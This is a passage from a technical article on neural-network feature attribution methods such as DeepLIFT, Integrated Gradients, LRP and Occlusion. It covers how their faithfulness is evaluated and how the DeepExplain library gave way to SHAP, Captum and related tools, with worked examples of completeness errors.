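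Occlusion-1 was the best at identifying the few most important features. Its correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew in every experiment. Because the correlation is guaranteed to be perfect at $n = 1$, the rate of decline is more informative than the starting value. On the simpler models, the correlation stayed fairly high even for medium-sized sets of features. For effects that involve many features, Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP.

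Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed closely except on the LSTM. The paper uses the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ to show how multiplicative units, such as those in an LSTM, break DeepLIFT's completeness. At the input (3, 2) the output is 4, but DeepLIFT, computed as a modified gradient, attributes 4 to each feature, for a total of 8, while the Integrated Gradients attributions sum to 4.

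In some cases, such as the MNIST MLP with tanh, Gradient × Input was closer to Occlusion-1 than the other gradient-based methods were. This suggests that the slope at the input was close to the average slope as a single feature moved to zero. ε-LRP matched Gradient × Input on ReLU networks and failed with sigmoid and softplus, as expected from its formula.

On film reviews with the MLP, all the methods agreed and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every $n$. Ancona and colleagues conclude that the network is nearly linear and that each word contributes regardless of its context. Given the counterexample above, only the claim about context follows from this result. That is still useful to know, especially as the LSTM, which can take word order into account, was no more accurate.

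The researchers also conclude that inputs can contain evidence against the target class, because signed attributions reached correlations near 1 for some values of $n$. This isn't a strong argument, since all-positive attributions could correlate just as well. The handwritten zero is better evidence, because removing the pixels with negative attributions raised the score. On Inception V3, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature's effect was positive or negative, and their maps were noisy.

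### The trouble with removing pixels

All these results depend on using zero to represent an absent input. Zero is mid-grey on the rescaled MNIST images, so "removing" a background pixel changes its shade to one closer to the digit's.

The opening example also depends on this choice. If the background had been 0, it would have matched the baseline, and Integrated Gradients would have assigned no attribution to the middle of the digit. A method can attribute importance to missing ink only if the baseline differs from the background value. So the baseline partly determines which map looks more insightful, regardless of the network.

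Ancona and colleagues defend replacing missing inputs with zero by noting that networks often give outputs near zero for an all-zero input, but they accept that the choice is arbitrary. They rejected the alternative of averaging over plausible values for the missing pixels because it is extremely slow, works only for images and brings little improvement.

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) chose baselines by experiment for *DocXEval*, a benchmark for models that read scanned documents. They replaced random portions of the input, from 10% to 80%, with each candidate baseline and kept the one that reduced the model's performance least. For one model, they kept an average image for the pixels and a mask token for the text. They reasoned that every baseline removes information, so any extra damage probably comes from inputs that are unfamiliar to the model. That is plausible, but a baseline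 could also do less damage because it leaves more information in place.

Sensitivity-n has a serious problem because it tests networks on inputs unlike any they saw in training. At the top of its range, it replaces about 630 of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect of such inputs by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. One network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the originals to 0.5%. New networks trained on the damaged images reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

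*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) objects to Sensitivity-n because a large change in output may show only that the altered input is unlike the network's training data.

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They remove the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, train five new networks from scratch, and measure how far accuracy falls. They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information. With the worst possible ranking, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features had been removed and removal of the informative ones began.

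On three sets of photographs, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better under ROAR than a random ranking. However, ROAR measures something different from Sensitivity-n. It trains a new network, which can learn to use pixels that the original ignored, so a method could describe the original network correctly and still score badly. If pixels are redundant, accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also reports that ROAR can rank methods differently depending on whether researchers remove the most or the least important pixels first.

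### Maps that still look like the input

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a simpler test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a lot.

Randomising a network's layers changed the plain gradients. But in the maps from Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a photographed bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The ranking of pixels by absolute attribution also stayed similar. When signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and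 the shape of an MNIST digit still showed clearly in both methods' maps.

The cause is the multiplication by the input. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) points out that the input doesn't depend on the network's weights. Without the multiplication, Integrated Gradients maps for a network with shuffled labels looked almost random. The effect is strongest when the background is exactly zero, because the product is then zero everywhere outside the digit. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found the same outline with Gradient × Input and proposed a modification that removes it.

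Attributions can be correct even when the map looks like a noisy copy of the image. For example, a linear model with random weights $w_i$ produces such a map, yet its contributions are exactly $w_i x_i$ and satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$. Readers may mistake the outline in the map for something the network learned. DeepExplain users should therefore keep the signs and compare the result with a map from a randomised network.

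### Do the later metrics agree?

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, built directly on the Sensitivity-n test. Their measure, infidelity, replaces the correlation with an average squared error. For random sets of removed features it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_A\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in A} R_i - \big(S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_A=0]})\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Unlike the Sensitivity-n score, the infidelity score changes when the attributions are doubled. Infidelity also allows other changes to the input, such as adding noise or hiding whole squares of pixels. Yeh and colleagues call removing random pixels "somewhat meaningless" because the surrounding pixels contain nearly the same information.

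They also proved that which method has the lowest infidelity depends on how the test changes the input. Occlusion-1 has the lowest possible infidelity when the test removes one feature at a time, and Shapley values do when it removes sets of features with a particular weighting by size. For tiny changes to single features, the best explanation approaches the plain gradient. A ranking of methods therefore partly reflects the researchers' choice of change.

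Removal tests can also miss features that matter. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, give the example $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with both inputs at 1 and a third input that the model ignores. Either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is enough to produce the output, so removing only one of them changes nothing. A ranking that puts $x_1$ first and the ignored input second gets the same removal score as one that puts the ignored input first. Occlusion-1 gives all three inputs zero here, even though it satisfies Sensitivity-1.

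Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such conflicts are general. They compared three measures: infidelity, how much the score falls without the selected features, and how much of it remains with only those features. Any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that none of the three is correct in itself, because an attribution can be read as several different claims about a model. Which claim matters depends on the use, such as telling a loan applicant the main reasons for a refusal.

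In practice, Sensitivity-n agrees only partly with other faithfulness metrics. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on four document models and eight datasets, using 17 metrics. Sensitivity-n scores had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with most of the other faithfulness metrics. A similar metric, faithfulness correlation, correlated more strongly with several of them. As Shanklin and colleagues define it, faithfulness correlation is essentially the calculation Ancona and colleagues made, with random sets of a fixed size and a Pearson correlation. Infidelity, in a version that adds noise to the input, didn't correlate with the other metrics and gave nearly all the methods the same score.

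Occlusion performed best overall, but it had an advantage because many of the metrics replace features with the same baselines it uses. Integrated Gradients was also near the top, while Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT were near the bottom on most metrics. The gap between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients is compatible with Ancona and colleagues' findings, because these models were transformers, whose attention layers multiply computed values, as an LSTM's gates do.

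Even this much agreement may not hold in other settings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. It recommends reporting several metrics and how they disagree. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) says that results from different papers can't be compared because the papers use inconsistent baselines and thresholds.

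Attribution methods are hard to test because nobody knows the true attributions for an ordinary network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built networks in which part of the answer is known. They arranged four photographs in a grid and gave each its own classifier, with no connection to the other three photographs. Any attribution to a disconnected photograph is therefore a mistake, and some methods made such mistakes. This test avoids removing pixels, but it can catch only one kind of error, and only in specially built networks.

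A method can also do well on these metrics and still be of little help to people. Saifullah and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients was among the four best methods for faithfulness, but that it often spread importance across an entire document in patterns that were hard to interpret.

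## How SHAP, Captum and other tools replaced DeepExplain

Researchers still use most of the methods in DeepExplain. Saifullah and colleagues tested several of them on document models in 2026. But the library works only with TensorFlow 1, which Google replaced in 2019, and Ancona never merged a fix. Anyone who wants to use DeepLIFT today is better off with SHAP or Captum, two larger libraries that adopted some of DeepExplain's ideas and fixed one of its faults.

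### Why TensorFlow 2 broke the library

Ancona and colleagues presented gradient overrides partly as a convenience, since TensorFlow's own gradient function, `tf.gradients()`, handled most of the computation. But the overrides made DeepExplain dependent on how TensorFlow 1 stored a model.

A gradient override affects only the operations that TensorFlow adds to its graph afterwards, so a model built before the `with DeepExplain` block keeps its ordinary gradients. According to the README reproduced on ecosyste.ms, users can either build and train the model inside the block, or train it elsewhere and then build a second copy inside the block with the trained weights. The second option requires the code that builds the model, even if the trained model is already in memory.

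By default, TensorFlow 2 runs each operation as soon as Python reaches it (eager execution), so `tf.gradients()` has no stored graph to work back through. Calling it produces an error that points to `tf.GradientTape`, which records operations as they run and computes gradients from the record. A user trying to draw a saliency map with software other than DeepExplain posted this error in *eager execution error in tensorflow for tf gradienttape*.

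In Lightrun's *compatibility problem with tensorflow 2*, a copy of an issue from DeepExplain's GitHub page, a user reports that the library failed to import. The cause was the default value of the `session` argument, `tf.get_default_session()`. Python evaluates default values when it defines a function, so the import called `tf.get_default_session()`, which doesn't exist in TensorFlow 2.

That one line would be easy to change, but the rest is harder because DeepExplain relies on low-level features that TensorFlow 2 reworked. Someone replying to the issue warned that porting the library might not be straightforward. The suggested workaround was to turn off eager execution, or all of version 2's new behaviour, which more or less means running TensorFlow 1 inside TensorFlow 2.

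Other projects had the same problem. Theodo's *Interpretability of Deep Learning Models with Tensorflow 2.0* describes an attempt to override the gradients of ReLU layers for guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass. The attempt used the same registration technique as DeepExplain, but the technique failed in TensorFlow 2. In a GitHub discussion, a contributor explained that SHAP's code wasn't capturing operations in eager mode because TensorFlow exposed a single bundled call instead of the individual operations inside it. The contributor couldn't say when a fix would be ready.

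### The end of maintenance

In an older README that survives in a GitHub copy, Ancona wrote that PyTorch support was planned. The later README replaces that line with a notice that only TensorFlow 1 works, and mentions an open pull request (a proposed change that the owner hasn't accepted) for TensorFlow 2. That change works only with eager execution turned off, so it helps users little more than the workaround does. Both READMEs describe the library as still in active development.

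At least one other attempt exists, a copy of DeepExplain for TensorFlow 1 and 2 that Lelidis published in *Master Thesis code*. Ancona also wrote TorchPruner, a separate PyTorch library that combines attribution measures with tools for removing parts of a network.

In November 2024, a software directory listed DeepExplain's last commit as about four years old, which puts it around 2020. It also listed 734 stars and 133 forks (copies made by other users). In March 2026, Ancona's GitHub profile showed 761 stars and 135 forks for the library. The figures below for the other libraries come from Ecosyste.ms' *tf-explain*, SourcePulse's *captum by pytorch* and, for SHAP, Ecosyste.ms' *Topic* page on interpretability.

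| Library | GitHub stars | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DeepExplain | 761 | March 2026 |
| tf-explain | 1,026 | May 2025 |
| Captum | 5,407 | February 2026 |
| SHAP | 24,874 | January 2026 |

People can star a project just to bookmark it, so these numbers measure attention rather than use. DeepExplain gained 27 stars in 16 months, years after its last commit, but a star doesn't show whether the person got the code to run. SHAP also leads partly because it covers every kind of machine-learning model, not only neural networks.

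### What SHAP changed

SHAP is built around Shapley values. Its method for neural networks, DeepExplainer (also known as DeepSHAP), combines them with DeepLIFT. According to the README from the Kundaje Lab, which maintains DeepLIFT, Ancona and colleagues' work inspired DeepExplainer, which also overrides gradients.

DeepExplain usually loses completeness in operations that combine two signals, such as the gates of an LSTM. SHAP has a rule for these operations that preserves completeness. It also has a rule for max-pooling, which credits either the unit that is largest for the actual input or the one that was largest for the baseline. In the earlier example, with inputs (3, 1) and baseline values (0, 2), the ordinary gradient gave the first input 3, although the output rose by only 1. Captum's version of the max-pooling rule credits a rise to the input that is largest now, so the first input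 gets 1.

The second difference is that DeepExplain uses one baseline for every input in a call. That may be fine for photographs, but it doesn't suit DNA, where an all-zero baseline would represent a sequence with no letters. Genomics researchers often use shuffled versions of the input sequence as baselines instead, preserving how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. Each sequence then needs its own baselines, usually several, and researchers average the attributions over them. One of DeepLIFT's maintainers added support for this to SHAP.

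This flexibility can make SHAP slower. It sends one input and all its baselines through the GPU together, while DeepExplain sends many inputs with the same baseline. For 1,000 images and a single black baseline, SHAP needs 1,000 tiny batches, while DeepExplain could use a few large ones. For ten DNA sequences with 100 shuffled baselines each, SHAP needs only ten batches, while DeepExplain would need 1,000 separate calls. The maintainers recommend SHAP for gates, attention, input-specific baselines or large sets of baselines, and DeepExplain for many inputs with few baselines. However, they tested their own software with TensorFlow 1.14, and the advice about DeepExplain only helps people still using TensorFlow 1.

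None of the replacements implements RevealCancel, the DeepLIFT rule that handles functions like the minimum. Users who want it still need Kundaje Lab's software, which supports fewer kinds of network.

Two other libraries served TensorFlow and Keras users. One of them, iNNvestigate, offered a wider set of LRP rules than DeepExplain, as well as PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which DeepExplain lacks. Its developers built every method from forward and backward computations for each layer.

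The other, tf-explain, was designed for TensorFlow 2 from the start. Theodo's *Introducing tf-explain* describes its methods as callbacks, functions that Keras can run during training, so a user can see how an explanation changes as the network learns. The company Sicara created the project in July 2019 and last updated it in June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms.

### Captum

Facebook, now Meta, launched Captum in 2019 as an interpretability library for PyTorch, which other tools supported poorly. Later versions added LRP and methods that score how much each part of a prompt contributed to the text a language model generated.

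PyTorch runs operations immediately, as TensorFlow 2 does, but this is much less of a problem for Captum because PyTorch supports hooks, which are functions that run when data or gradients pass through a chosen part of a model. Captum attaches hooks to the nonlinear parts of a finished network and removes them afterwards, without rebuilding the network. For DeepLIFT, it runs the inputs and their baselines through the network in one batch. Captum then has both sets of values at each nonlinearity and can replace the slope with the average slope from Proposition 2.

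Captum's DeepLift documentation cites Ancona and colleagues, alongside the original DeepLIFT paper, for the gradient formulation. It also cites them for the `multiply_by_inputs` option. By default, this option multiplies the modified gradient by the difference between input and baseline, which gives what Ancona calls global attributions. Turning it off returns the modified gradient alone, which the documentation calls local.

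That second label is slightly imprecise, because DeepLIFT's modified gradient still depends on the baseline. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the true slope is 0, but DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives ½, the average slope between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$.

Captum also accepts a separate baseline for each input and can return the completeness error, which is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output. LSTMs are still difficult to handle because PyTorch's built-in version doesn't expose its internal tanh and sigmoid steps, so Captum can't attach hooks to them. According to the documentation, users should build their own LSTM from smaller parts.

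### Repairing multiplication

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, on which DeepLIFT lost completeness earlier, also illustrates SHAP's rule for multiplication. At the input (2, 3), the two ReLUs output $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, so the final output is 3. At the zero baseline, both ReLUs output 0, so the attributions should sum to 3.

DeepLIFT, computed as in the paper, uses the ordinary gradient for the multiplication. The slope with respect to each factor is the value of the other factor, so it is 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The first ReLU's input went from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its average slope is ½. The second ReLU's average slope is 1. That gives

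$$R_1 = 2 \times \tfrac12 \times 3 = 3, \qquad R_2 = 3 \times 1 \times 1 = 3.$$

The total is 6, twice what it should be.

Integrated Gradients follows the straight path from the baseline. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the ReLUs output $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$ and $3\alpha$. The first one is off until halfway, so only the second half of the path counts:

$$R_1 = 2\int_{1/2}^{1} 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 2.25, \qquad R_2 = 3\int_{1/2}^{1} (2\alpha - 1)\,d\alpha = 0.75.$$

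SHAP's rule treats the multiplication as a game with two players. It works out how much the product changes when $a$ moves from its baseline value $\bar a$ to its actual value, first with $b$ still at its baseline and then with $b$ already moved, and takes the average:

$$C_a = \tfrac12\big[(a\bar b - \bar a\bar b) + (ab - \bar a b)\big] = (a - \bar a)\,\frac{b + \bar b}{2}.$$

The rule for $b$ is the same with the letters swapped. Here each factor gets 1.5, and passing those amounts back through the ReLUs gives each feature 1.5.

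| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT as in the paper | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Occlusion-1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT with SHAP's split | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

With a zero baseline, the split is the half-rule that LRP researchers use for gates. With a nonzero baseline, the two shares can be unequal. Suppose an LSTM gate goes from 0.5 to 0.9 while the signal it controls goes from 2 to 4. The product rises from 1 to 3.6, a change of 2.6. The split gives the gate 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the signal 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, which add up to 2.6. Multiplying each change by the ordinary gradient instead gives 1.6 and 1.8, or 3.4 in total.

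It isn't obvious that a gate should get any credit. In a 2018 comparison of explanation methods on language tasks, Poerner and colleagues treated the gate as a fixed weight and gave all the credit to the signal. The DeepLIFT maintainers note this difference from SHAP but haven't studied which approach is better. Completeness doesn't determine the choice either, since many ways of dividing 2.6 between two numbers are complete.

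By June 2026, the source code in Captum's documentation had the same symmetric split, with a comment identifying it as SHAP's. The code applies it to multiplication, division, and the minimum and maximum of two signals. A related rule covers matrix multiplication, which attention layers rely on. Older installed versions may lack these rules, so the completeness error is worth checking on any model with gates or attention.

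Under the rule for minimums, the attributions depend on how the programmer wrote the function. If a PyTorch model calls the minimum function directly, the rule gives (½, ½) for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), which matches RevealCancel and the Shapley values. If the model computes the minimum as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, Captum uses Rescale and gives (1, 0). Both results pass the completeness check.

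### When an operation is missing from the list

Replacing gradients works only for the operations a library covers. PyTorch tools commonly keep a list of nonlinear layers and treat anything not on the list as linear. A custom layer can therefore receive the wrong rule without causing an error.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows how much this can matter. tangermeme is a Python library for analysing models of DNA and similar sequences, with its own version of SHAP's DeepLIFT method. The tutorial uses a convolutional network that predicts where a protein called GATA2 will bind to DNA. The network reads 2,114 letters and produces two outputs: a total count, which measures overall binding, and a profile of how the binding is spread over 1,000 positions. The test input was a random sequence with a strong GATA2 binding pattern, AGATAAG, in the middle, and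 20 shuffled copies served as baselines.

For the count, tangermeme and Captum gave the same attributions, with completeness errors of around 10⁻⁷, about as small as ordinary computer arithmetic allows.

The profile first had to become a single number. The tutorial's code did this by multiplying each position's raw score by its softmax probability and adding up the results. That multiplication isn't linear, and it wasn't on either library's list. The completeness errors came out between 0.66 and 1.40. After the tutorial's author added the operation to tangermeme's list, they fell back to around 10⁻⁷, with the largest at about 7 × 10⁻⁷. (The first attempt to add it crashed, because the rule needs a layer whose output is the same size as its input. The multiplication had to go into a layer of its own, separate from the sum.)

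The faulty attributions looked plausible because they still highlighted AGATAAG, though with values that were too high. The error was clearer with a weaker pattern, GATAA, which was highlighted in the uncorrected map but not in the corrected one. The network's predicted profile for that sequence had no clear peaks, which supports the corrected map. A biologist who saw only the uncorrected map could easily have concluded that the network had found a binding site.

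tangermeme printed a warning about the large errors. The version of Captum in the test printed nothing about them, and had no official way to add a layer to the list. The author had to edit a dictionary inside Captum's code, after which the two libraries agreed again.

Captum's built-in completeness check could also be misleading. Attributions for DNA models need a correction because having one letter at a position rules out the other three, and Captum calculated the completeness error after this correction instead of before it. On the count output, where the attributions were right, the check reported errors of about −2.3 to −3.8.

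Captum's June 2026 code has a rule for multiplying two signals, the step that failed here, so the same test might well pass now. Other operations that lack a rule can still cause errors. According to the tutorial's rough guide, errors regularly above 0.01 suggest a missing operation, while harmless rounding errors are usually below 0.001. Rounding errors are larger on GPUs, up to about 10⁻⁴ on the count output, so a doubtful case is worth repeating on a CPU or at higher numerical precision.
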